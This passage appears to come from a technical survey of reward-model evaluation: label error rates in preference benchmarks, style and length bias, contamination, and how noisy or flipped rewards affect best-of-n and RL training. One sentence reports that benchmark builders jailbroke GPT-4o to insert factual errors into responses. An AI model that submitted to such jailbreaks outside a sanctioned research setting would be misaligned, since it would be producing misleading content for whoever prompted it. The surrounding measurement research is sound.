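The 27.5% measures disagreement with GPT-4, which also makes mistakes. Without the ties and unusable pairs, the disagreement rate is 28.8%. If GPT-4 and the annotators erred independently and equally often, each would have to be wrong about 17% of the time to disagree this much. If GPT-4 was the better judge, the annotators made more of the errors.

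A newer audit of HH-RLHF's test set points to a similar rate. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare pairs with similar pairs whose labels seemed to contradict them. It judged 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs to be mislabeled. But when Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the work on the audited pairs, any two of the three judges agreed on only 60% to 68% of them. Of the 191 errors that Gemini confirmed among pairs flagged as suspicious by Song and colleagues' method, at least one other judge confirmed 118, and both confirmed 38. Song and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to how readily each judge calls a label wrong.

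Land and Bikel audited four benchmarks for reward models and judges, along with some multiple-choice tests. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that relates a test-taker's ability to the chance of answering an item correctly. On a correctly labelled item, stronger models usually do better. If the label is wrong, stronger models tend to do worse, because they more often pick the response that the label marks as inferior. Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models and flagged every item on which the second pattern fitted better. Adding up their counts by benchmark gives:

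| Benchmark | Items analysed | Flagged | Highest share in a subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench* | 2,126 | 4% | 13% (Chat) |
| *RewardBench 2* | 1,373 | 10% | 21% (Precise instruction following) |
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 7% | 32% (Chat, hard) |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 9% | 14% (Knowledge) |

One flagged item is a question about business etiquette in Japan. The benchmark's preferred response says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, while the other gives sound advice about hierarchy and formal titles.

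GPT-5.4 reviewed the arguments of models on both sides and classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. The flags therefore miss some bad labels and include some good ones. On a hard question, weak models may guess while strong ones choose the same plausible wrong answer, which produces the same pattern as a labelling error. GPT-5.4 may also share the preferences of the models it was checking. For these reasons, Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason to review an item, not as a new label.

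These audits count all label errors, and many aren't random. Some come from labelling rules that consistently favour one kind of response, and the flip formula doesn't describe those. Others arise when a benchmark copies a wrong answer from an older dataset and repeats it across several versions of a prompt. These errors are clustered in the same way as the items.

Some pairs have no right label. One pair in RM-Bench, for example, consists of two Go functions that filter a list with the same test. The label on such a pair is random, so every reward model will agree with it half the time on average. If 10% of a benchmark consists of such pairs, they shrink the gaps between models as much as a 5% rate of flipped labels. The graded scale that Afsharrad and colleagues use has a middle level for these pairs, so annotators don't have to pick a winner at random. A benchmark builder then has to drop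 the pairs or decide how to score them.

### More labels or more items

Asking three people to label each pair and taking the majority lowers a 15% error rate to 6.1%, provided that their mistakes are independent. The cost is three times as many labels. The same money could buy single labels on three times as many pairs, and for comparing two reward models this is the better purchase:

| 3,000 labels spent on | Observed gap between A and B | 95% interval |
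|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs with three labels each | 1.8 points | ±2.0 |
| 3,000 pairs with one label each | 1.4 points | ±1.1 |

Only the second option would usually detect the difference. The calculation leaves out the cost of finding prompts and generating responses. When new pairs are expensive, that cost favours the first option. Measuring true accuracy also requires several labels per pair, because 15% of single labels are wrong however large the set is.

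Adjudication, in which an expert or a strong model makes the final decision on doubtful items, takes less work because it covers only part of the benchmark, but it also finds only some of the errors. Song and colleagues sent 450 of the 8,552 test pairs to Gemini, which confirmed that 191 were faulty. If 18.4% of the whole test set is faulty, it contains about 1,570 bad pairs, and Gemini confirmed roughly an eighth of them. Correcting or removing those 191 pairs raised the measured accuracy of a model trained on the original data from 68.5% to 69.2%.

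Land and Bikel's method finds errors more efficiently, but it needs answers from many models. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items, leaving out matters of taste, were mislabelled. The share fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven.

### Judges whose verdicts vary

A language model that writes out its reasoning before choosing a response may reach a different verdict if it judges the same responses again, unlike an ordinary reward model. In Liu and colleagues' relabelling, GPT-4's four verdicts split evenly on 2,368 training pairs, or 3.1%. Four tosses of a fair coin split evenly 37.5% of the time, so GPT-4 would have to choose at random on about 8% of the pairs to produce that many ties.

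Running the judge $K$ times on each item and averaging the results reduces this part of the error. Miller writes the variance of the measured accuracy as

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

where $x$ is the judge's chance of being right on an item, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs on that item. If the chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, the two terms are 1/12 and 1/6 for a single run. Two runs cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. Even unlimited runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the differences between items remain. The cost grows in proportion to $K$, so after a few runs new items are the better investment.

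Averaging works especially well when combined with pairing. Wang's example compares two language models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. An unpaired comparison of single runs can detect a difference of 11 points or more. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Miller advises against removing the variation between runs by setting the judge's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick its most probable next word. A judge that was right 40% of the time on some pair may then be wrong every time, so the variation between runs becomes a fixed error on that pair. In Miller's true-or-false example, the variance between items rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single run before the change.

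Repeated runs of one judge also don't measure the variation between judges or between wordings of the judge's instructions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the true ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a reward benchmark for AI agents, scores each response with three different judges and takes the median. Another judge then compares the two responses in each pair directly, and the benchmark keeps only the pairs where this comparison agrees with the median scores. This requires several judgements per item and probably makes the benchmark easier, because judges are most likely to disagree on close pairs.

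## Systematic error in a benchmark score

Adding items to a benchmark narrows the confidence interval around a reward model's accuracy, but the interval covers only random error. If the labels or test pairs favour something other than quality, new items from the same source will too. The measured accuracy then converges to a wrong value, and a worse reward model can rank above a better one.

### Labels that favour the longer response

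Suppose 80% of a benchmark's pairs are labeled correctly. On the other 20%, annotators always marked the longer response as chosen, but in half of those pairs the longer response is worse. One reward model ranks every pair correctly. Another picks the longer response on that 20% and ranks 98% of the remaining pairs correctly.

| Pairs | Share of benchmark | Perfect model agrees with label | Length-following model agrees with label | Length-following model is right |
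|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels are right | 80% | 80% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Labels follow length, longer is better | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Labels follow length, longer is worse | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| **Total** | 100% | **90%** | **98.4%** | **88.4%** |

The perfect model scores 90% and the length-following model scores 98.4%, although its true accuracy is 88.4%. For any reward model,

$$\text{measured accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = P(\text{model and label both wrong}) - P(\text{only the label wrong})$$

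The length-following model gains 10 points because its errors match those in the labels, while the perfect model loses 10 points because it disagrees with every wrong label. If 10% of the labels were wrong at random instead, the perfect model would score 90% and the length-following model 80.7%, which is the correct ranking.

Adding more pairs makes the false ranking more statistically certain. The length-following model's lead is 8.4 ± 2.0 points on 1,000 pairs and 8.4 ± 0.6 on 10,000. About 120 pairs are enough for an 80% chance of finding the lead statistically significant. If the length-following model ranked only 87.5% of the correctly labelled pairs correctly, it would still tie with the perfect model at 90%, although its true accuracy would be 80%.

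Real labels have biases like this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's views. Automatic labels can be biased too. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that the reward model ArmoRM, which had scored many of the responses in their training data, often rated those from an 8-billion-parameter model above those from 70-billion-parameter models. They suspected a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted 0.1 from the scores of the smaller model's responses. This correction assumes that the larger models wrote better responses.

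### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that annotators' working conditions could also bias labels. Their argument runs as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Sustained distress changes which response a rater prefers. If an unstrained rater prefers some response with probability $p_0$, a strained one prefers it with probability $p_0 + \delta$.
2. If a share $f$ of the labels comes from strained raters, the pooled probability is $p_0 + f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53:47.
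3. Raters with the same employer and workload may shift together. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels are only as precise as those of about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the 3-point shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size.
4. A reward model that fits the pooled labels gives the favoured response an extra $\ln(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.12$ points.
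5. Training with a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ can multiply the odds of that response by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, which is about 3.3 for $\lambda = 0.1$.
6. If the benchmark's labels come from the same raters, they contain the same shift, so the reward model's accuracy doesn't reveal it.

Step 2 also explains why more labels per pair don't help. On an evenly matched pair, a single label has a 53% chance of favouring the response that strained raters like. The chance rises to 73% for the majority of 101 independent labels and 97% for the majority of 1,001.

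A shift in one direction survives averaging whatever its cause, but the algebra doesn't establish that strain causes such a shift. If strain pushed different raters in different directions, $\delta$ would average out and the effect would be random error. The evidence of distress comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who rank responses. Nobody has measured the correlation between such raters.

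The rest of the paper proposes an audit. It predicts that strained raters reward immediate comfort and unconditional validation, so a model trained on their labels should show these habits mostly when users write about distress. The pilot would give 200 prompts, a quarter of them neutral, to three successive training stages of an open model, Tülu 3 8B. It would test only whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. It can't test the claim about raters, because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model's training. A direct test needs records of raters' exposure to disturbing material, which are proprietary, or an experiment in which the same people label under different conditions.

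### Pairs in which the better response also looks better

A benchmark can mislead even when every label is right. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that in *RewardBench*'s maths pairs, the chosen response often puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the rejected one puts it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model could score well on such pairs by preferring the boxed answer, without checking any mathematics. The same paper adds that this design favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4.

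*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to how benchmark builders save money. They often take the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so the two responses also differ in style.

In most RM-Bench pairs, GPT-4o wrote both responses and the rejected one contains an error, so a reward model can't find the better response by recognising which model wrote it. For chat prompts, Liu, Yao and colleagues used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o insert a factual mistake, which human annotators then verified. For maths and code, they sampled several responses and used answer keys and unit tests to pick a right one and a wrong one. In one group of safety prompts, however, the harmful responses come from an uncensored Llama model.

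GPT-4o then rewrites each response. The original is detailed and uses Markdown, a notation for headings, bold text and lists. A second version removes the Markdown, and a third is a concise summary. Pairing every style of the right response with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. For one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the accuracies on chat prompts were:

| Style of the right response | Wrong response is concise | Wrong response is detailed | Wrong response is detailed with Markdown |
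|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Detailed | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| Detailed with Markdown | 100% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

The diagonal, where the styles match, gives the Normal accuracy of 72%. The three cells below it, where the right response is more elaborate, give the Easy accuracy of 93%. The three cells above it give the Hard accuracy of 19%. This reward model could often tell right from wrong when the styles matched, but it usually chose a more elaborate wrong response over a plainer right one.

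A reward model that scored responses only on style would get 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal by chance, and 0% on Hard. Its average would be 50%, the same as random guessing. On pairs where the better response always has the more elaborate style, it would get 100%.

### RM-Bench scores in 2024 and later

In *RM-Bench*, the reward model with the best overall average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had a Hard accuracy of only 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. It did worst on maths and code, with Hard accuracies of 28.4% and 30.7%. The paper's abstract reports this single model's 46.6% as the average for state-of-the-art models under style interference. Of the 20 models in the main table, seven scored above 50% on Hard and thirteen scored below.

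Later models do much better. The 2024 rows below come from Liu, Yao and colleagues. The 2025 rows come from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, whose authors built the models in those rows.

| Reward model | Year | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 2024 | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% | 63.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
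| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 74.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 82.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 92.8% |
| The same model trained on more pairs (40M version) | 2025 | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

Most of the improvement since 2024 is on Hard. The table also shows that the average can hide a model's bias. RM-Mistral and SOLAR have similar averages, but RM-Mistral favours elaborate responses, while SOLAR does better when the right response is the plainer one. High accuracy on Hard alone could therefore come from a bias towards plain text. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out, a reward model that judges content should score highly on all three splits.

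The 86.5% may be inflated, because Land and Bikel suspect that the model's training data overlaps with the benchmarks. But other kinds of evaluators now reach similar scores. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a judge that works from lists of criteria and comes within 1.1 points of a Skywork reward model on all three splits. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 91.5% for a language model that follows written evaluation procedures. Style clearly interferes less than it did in 2024, though these scores don't rule out biases towards properties that RM-Bench doesn't vary, such as tone.

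### Labels from a relative of the reward model

If one language model labels both the training data and the benchmark, a reward model can score well by learning that labeller's preferences. The benchmark then measures agreement with the labeller, including on pairs where the labeller is wrong.

The best experiment on such kinship concerns language models and judges, so it applies to reward models only by analogy. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of a "student" model on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge the students against each other. Their leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under both teachers, as a share of that average. For example, if each student wins 60% of comparisons under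 its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. The average scores on two benchmarks were:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't necessarily mean that the two judges were fair. If they had the same preferences, each would favour both students equally and the score would be zero. A labeller from another company may therefore not be independent.

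Li and colleagues also count two models as related if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or if both belong to the same family. Reward models can be related in these ways too. ArmoRM labeled 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs in the first Skywork dataset. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B was trained on a later version of that dataset, with added GPT-4o ratings of how much better each chosen response was. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) takes this shared history into account when the INF-ORM and Skywork models show the same bias, since their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models.

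Published scores hint that a benchmark can favor models related to the one that labeled its data. RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, uses ratings from GPT-4 with human checks. In the results that *Skywork-Reward-V2* compiles, GPT-4o beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RMB, 73.8% to 70.6%, but loses on JudgeBench, which tests correctness, 59.8% to 64.8%. This reversal doesn't prove favoritism, because GPT-4o may be better at judging helpfulness than correctness.

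*LegalRewardBench* (2026) checks directly for a related problem, a model's preference for its own writing. For pairs in which the judging model wrote one of the responses, the check takes how often the model picks its own response and subtracts how often the benchmark's label favours that response. A model that picks its own response 60% of the time when the labels do so 50% of the time has a self-bias of 10 percentage points. The paper concludes that self-bias isn't a dominant source of noise in the benchmark. But the check only works if the labels come from an unrelated source. If the labeller shares the model's preferences, both percentages rise and the difference stays near zero.

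### Test items seen in training

Lambert defines contamination as the use of evaluation data in training, whether or not it is intentional. The usual check searches the training data for long runs of words from the test prompts. After the *RewardBench* team warned them of an overlap, Liu, Zeng and colleagues ran the team's script, which looks for matches of 7 to 13 words:

| Training set | *RewardBench* prompts with a match | Contaminated training prompts |
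|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |

The overlap between the Skywork data and the test set was unintentional. Most of it came from prompts that Llama 3.1 405B had generated, and the *RewardBench* team suspects that Llama had been trained on the test prompts.

Retraining on the cleaned data raised scores slightly, from 92.5% to 93.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the 27-billion one, although removing contamination should lower them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the preferences in the removed pairs may have conflicted with those in *RewardBench*. The changes could also be chance, since random error on 2,985 pairs is about ±0.9 points. In addition, the overlap was in the prompts, while the Skywork pairs had their own responses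 and labels, so memorising them wouldn't reveal which *RewardBench* response was chosen.

Leaked answers are more harmful. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six test sets. The model averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for one trained on 15,000 clean examples. This literature has no comparable figure for reward models, but a reward model trained on a benchmark's own pairs and labels would probably gain too.

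Searching for matching words misses paraphrases and is impossible when the training data are secret. A developer can instead reword the test items. *reWordBench* (2025) applies changes that shouldn't affect which response is better, and finds that the accuracy of leading reward models drops substantially, sometimes to well below 50%. The affected models include the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model trained on the cleaned data. The paper suggests that the models may have overfitted to standard benchmarks, but memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because a model that had only memorised the original items would guess on the reworded ones and score about 50%. An accuracy well below 50% means that the rewording systematically leads the model to prefer the worse response.

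New items avoid contamination for as long as they stay out of training data. *RewardBench 2* uses mostly unpublished prompts for this reason, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. But *RewardBench 2* is also harder, so the drop isn't a measure of contamination. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from 93.1% to 71.8%. If it won each comparison 93.1% of the time, independently, it would beat three rejected responses 0.931³ = 80.7% of the time, so the new format alone could account for 12 of the 21 points. A better test is to write new items by the same procedure as the old ones. If a suspect model's accuracy falls by 6 points on the new items, while models whose training data is known to be clean lose 2, the 4-point difference estimates how much contamination inflated the suspect model's score.

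### Checks on the labels

Balancing styles and using fresh items don't correct biased labels. For tasks with checkable answers, a benchmark can avoid relying on anyone's preferences. PPE Correctness takes its labels from established tests of maths, coding, science and instruction following, with 32 responses to each prompt. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* comparison, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores higher than GPT-4o on *RewardBench* (94.4% against 86.7%) but lower on PPE Correctness (54.8% against 67.1%). The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the reversal doesn't show how much of QRM's lead came from biased pairs, but it does show that the ranking on *RewardBench* can't be used as a ranking by correctness. Verifiable labels leave out qualities such as tact, and they are only as reliable as the verifier.

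For everything else, a benchmark builder can have an independent source relabel a random sample. In the length example, a reliable second source would disagree with about 20 of 200 labels, and the original label would favour the longer response every time. If the errors were random and length were unrelated to quality, the chance of all 20 favouring the longer response would be about one in a million. The number of disagreements shows how many labels may be wrong, and their direction shows whether the errors are systematic. The check fails if both sources have the same bias, because they will agree on the pairs they both get wrong. For the strain hypothesis, the second group of raters would have to be different people working under different conditions.

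Subgroup scores report accuracy separately for pairs that differ in some property. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) splits *RewardBench* into "biased" and "unbiased" pairs for several properties, including length, word overlap with the prompt and exclamation marks. Existing corrections for length often raised accuracy on the unbiased pairs and lowered it on the biased ones, a trade-off that overall accuracy can hide.

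But subgroup scores need correct labels. In the length example, suppose that the longer response is better in half of the correctly labelled pairs. The scores would be:

| Reward model | Pairs where the label favours the longer response | Pairs where the label favours the shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 83.3% | 100% |
| Length-following | 98.7% | 98.0% |

These scores make the perfect model appear biased against long responses and the length-following model appear unbiased, so a developer who trusted them would correct the wrong model.

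## How optimisation acts on random reward errors

If a reward model's errors are all random and normally distributed, its true accuracy determines how much true reward a given amount of selection brings. More selection then always brings more true reward, though less than the same amount of selection would bring with a perfect reward model. Random errors with other distributions can give much worse results.

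### From accuracy to true reward

Let the score be the true reward plus noise, $r = r^* + z$. Both parts are normal and independent of each other, with variances $s^2$ and $\sigma^2$, and both are measured from their averages. The correlation between score and true reward is

$$\rho = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

To get the accuracy, take two random responses to the same prompt. Let $D^*$ be the difference between their true rewards and $D$ the difference between their scores, each rescaled to a variance of 1. These differences also have a correlation of $\rho$, so

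$$D = \rho\, D^* + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;W$$

where $W$ is another standard normal variable, independent of $D^*$. Now plot $(D^*, W)$ as a point in the plane. Every direction from the origin is equally likely. $D^*$ changes sign at the vertical axis, and $D$ changes sign at a line tilted away from that axis by the angle $\arccos\rho$. The reward model ranks the pair wrongly when the point falls in one of the two wedges between these lines. The wedges take up $2\arccos\rho$ of the full $2\pi$, which gives

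$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

The return on a higher score comes from the usual regression formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r] = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\, r = \rho^2\, r$$

A response that scores one unit higher is therefore better by $\rho^2$ units on average, and luck accounts for the rest.

| Accuracy | Correlation $\rho$ | True reward per unit of score, $\rho^2$ | Spread of the noise, relative to the true reward |
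|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.21 | 1.96 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 85% | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) start from the same assumptions and write the accuracy as an integral, which they evaluate numerically. The integral equals the arcsine formula. In their best-of-n experiment, some reward models were far from the predicted curve.

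The table assumes that the test pairs vary in quality as much as the policy's own responses do. Benchmark pairs often vary more. If their true rewards are spread twice as widely, a reward model that is 75% accurate on the policy's responses is 85% accurate on the benchmark with the same noise. A developer who looks up 85% in the table would expect 0.79 units of true reward per unit of score but get 0.50.

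### Best-of-n with a 75% accurate reward model

Call a reward model with normal noise and an accuracy of 75% model A (it is unrelated to the A and B compared on a benchmark earlier). Its noise is as widely spread as the true reward. In best-of-n, the top score lies above the average by $m_n$ standard deviations of the score, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. Multiplying by $\rho$ gives the gain in true reward. All gains below are in standard deviations of the true reward:

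| n | Rise in model A's score | Gain in true reward | Gain with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 |

At every n, random error accounts for half of the rise in score, and the policy gets 71% of the gain that a perfect reward model would give. The noise never turns that gain into a loss. Its effect looks larger when counted in samples, because a perfect reward model would need only about 27 responses to match model A's result with 256.

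Training with a KL penalty gives a similar result. The best policy under a penalty of strength $\lambda$ multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. With independent noise, this factor splits into $e^{r^*/\lambda}$ and $e^{z/\lambda}$, and the second part doesn't affect the distribution of true rewards. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a true reward with a standard deviation of 1, model A and a perfect reward model both raise the true reward by 2. Model A's policy ends up at a KL of 4 from the starting policy, compared with 2 for the perfect model's policy, because half of its KL comes from favouring responses with high noise.

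Even this overstates how much random errors harm a real policy, which can't adjust the probability of every response separately because the same weights set all the probabilities. Best-of-n picks individual responses, so the noise affects it in full.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained policies on open-ended questions with reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate. According to the normal-noise calculation, these should keep 89%, 71% and 45% of the possible gain, so going from 75% to 65% accuracy should reduce the gain more than going from 85% to 75%. In line with this, the policy trained with the 85% model had a net lead of only 4% over the one trained with the 75% model, while the 65% model's policy did much worse. This is weak support for the calculation, because GPT-4o compared the policies on only 200 prompts, too few to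 distinguish a 4% lead from none. The reward models also came from different stages of one training run, so their errors may not have been random.

### The signal left in a yes-or-no reward

For a verifier, let $f_+$ be the false positive rate and $f_-$ the false negative rate. Give it one right and one wrong response, and suppose that it errs on them independently. The chance that it accepts only the right one, minus the chance that it accepts only the wrong one, is

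$$J = (1-f_-)(1-f_+) - f_-f_+ = 1 - f_+ - f_-$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. It is also the average reward of right responses minus the average reward of wrong ones. If a tie counts as half a success, the verifier's accuracy on pairs of one right and one wrong response is $(1+J)/2$. A verifier that is right about every response has a $J$ of 1, and one that guesses has a $J$ of 0.

Real reward models can perform only slightly better than chance. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) tested RM-Mistral-7B, a code reward model, by accepting every output with a positive score. It measured a false positive rate of 53% and a false negative rate of 23.3%. These rates give a $J$ of 0.24, or a pair accuracy of 62%. The paper also derives a correction for known error rates.

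Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what $J$ does to training with GRPO. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma(p)$, so the average gap between right and wrong responses becomes $J/\sigma(p)$. In their simplified model of training, $p$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

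where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, the policy drifts without improving. Learning also stops if $p$ is 1, because a policy that never produces a right answer gives the verifier nothing to reward.

According to Rad and colleagues, noise slows learning when $J$ is positive but doesn't change where it ends ("rate, not fate"). They tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python programs and adding errors to the verdicts. Over two passes through the data, accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

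Two verifiers with the same $J$ can train a policy at different speeds, because $\sigma(p)$ depends on which errors they make. Suppose $J$ is 0.3 and the policy is wrong 90% of the time. A verifier with 60% false positives and 10% false negatives gives 19% of the clean learning speed. Swapping the two rates raises the speed to 27%. False positives slow learning more here because most responses are wrong, and only wrong responses can produce false positives. When the policy is right 90% of the time, false negatives slow learning more, by the same margin.

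The experiment's results match the first case. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues' policy scored 20.8 with a clean verifier. At a $J$ of 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

### Limits on "rate, not fate"

The claim is about unlimited training, but real training is always finite. The scores of 16.0 and 14.6 come from runs of fixed length. They are consistent with slow learning that would eventually catch up, but they don't show that it would.

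A KL penalty can make the loss permanent. If the verifier makes random errors, the average reward gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to $J$, while the penalty stays the same. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty has $e^{J/\lambda}$ times the starting odds of a right answer. If a policy starts at 10% accuracy and $\lambda = 0.2$, a clean verifier raises accuracy to 94%, but a verifier with $J = 0.4$ raises it to only 45%, however long training lasts. With a weaker penalty of $\lambda = 0.05$, both end above 99%.

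This differs from the result for model A, where noise left the true reward unchanged at a given $\lambda$. Adding noise to a numerical score leaves the average gap between good and bad responses intact, whereas flipping verdicts shrinks it.

Results also depend on the details of training. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which independent flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. These runs used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, but omitted clipping, the usual cap on how far one update can change a response's probability. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

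### Experiments with flipped verdicts

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with PPO and no KL penalty. They reversed the verdict on every response to a random share of the problems. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, did the same to groups of responses in Python programming, where unit tests supply the reward. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 problems and redrew the flips each time a problem came up. Flipping verdicts with probability $q$ makes both error rates $q$, so $J = 1-2q$.

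| Experiment | Verdicts flipped | J | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40% | 0.2 | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | 50% | 0 | 75.9% | Training collapsed |
| Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 0.4 | Below Qwen's | Training collapsed |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 15% | 0.7 | 81.4% | 81.6% |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 40% | 0.2 | 81.4% | 75.6% |

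The accuracies are the best that each run reached. Qwen's results fit the theory well, with modest losses until $J$ is close to zero. In the programming experiment with 20% of groups flipped, the average test reward late in training was within 1 point of the clean run's, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. That interval covers only variation between training runs, which were all judged on the same 90 problems.

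Llama's collapse contradicts the theory, which predicts slow learning at a $J$ of 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning, since it also did worse than Qwen with clean verdicts. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise found that a model's tolerance of bad rewards depends on how well it already handles the task. In its maths experiments with misleading rewards, Qwen2.5-7B still performed reasonably well, while Llama3.1-8B made no meaningful gains.

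Qwen's success doesn't fit the formula perfectly either. Qwen started at about 5% on the MATH-500 maths test. At that accuracy, flipping 40% of verdicts lowers $J/\sigma$ from 4.6 to 0.4, so learning should initially be over ten times slower. The formula describes GRPO, not PPO, but Qwen's rapid progress still needs another explanation.

Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen for phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking any answers, and its test score rose to 70.2% before declining. Most of its improvement on this test therefore required no information about which answers were right, so noise that removes such information will seem harmless.

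Memorised test questions may add to the problem. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen2.5's surprising gains on MATH-500 to contamination. The paper reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on newly generated calculations, which it couldn't have seen before, correct rewards brought steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards led to rapid collapse. These rewards were graded between 0 and 1, so $J$ doesn't strictly apply, but the pattern matches the predictions for positive, zero and negative $J$.

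### Flips with the same rate and different effects

Plesner and colleagues also compared four ways of flipping 10% of test results. Each program faced three tests, and its reward was the share it passed. In all four versions, $J$ for a single test result is 0.8. The best rewards on held-out problems were:

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
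| All tests for all responses to a problem | 0.891 | 0.900 |
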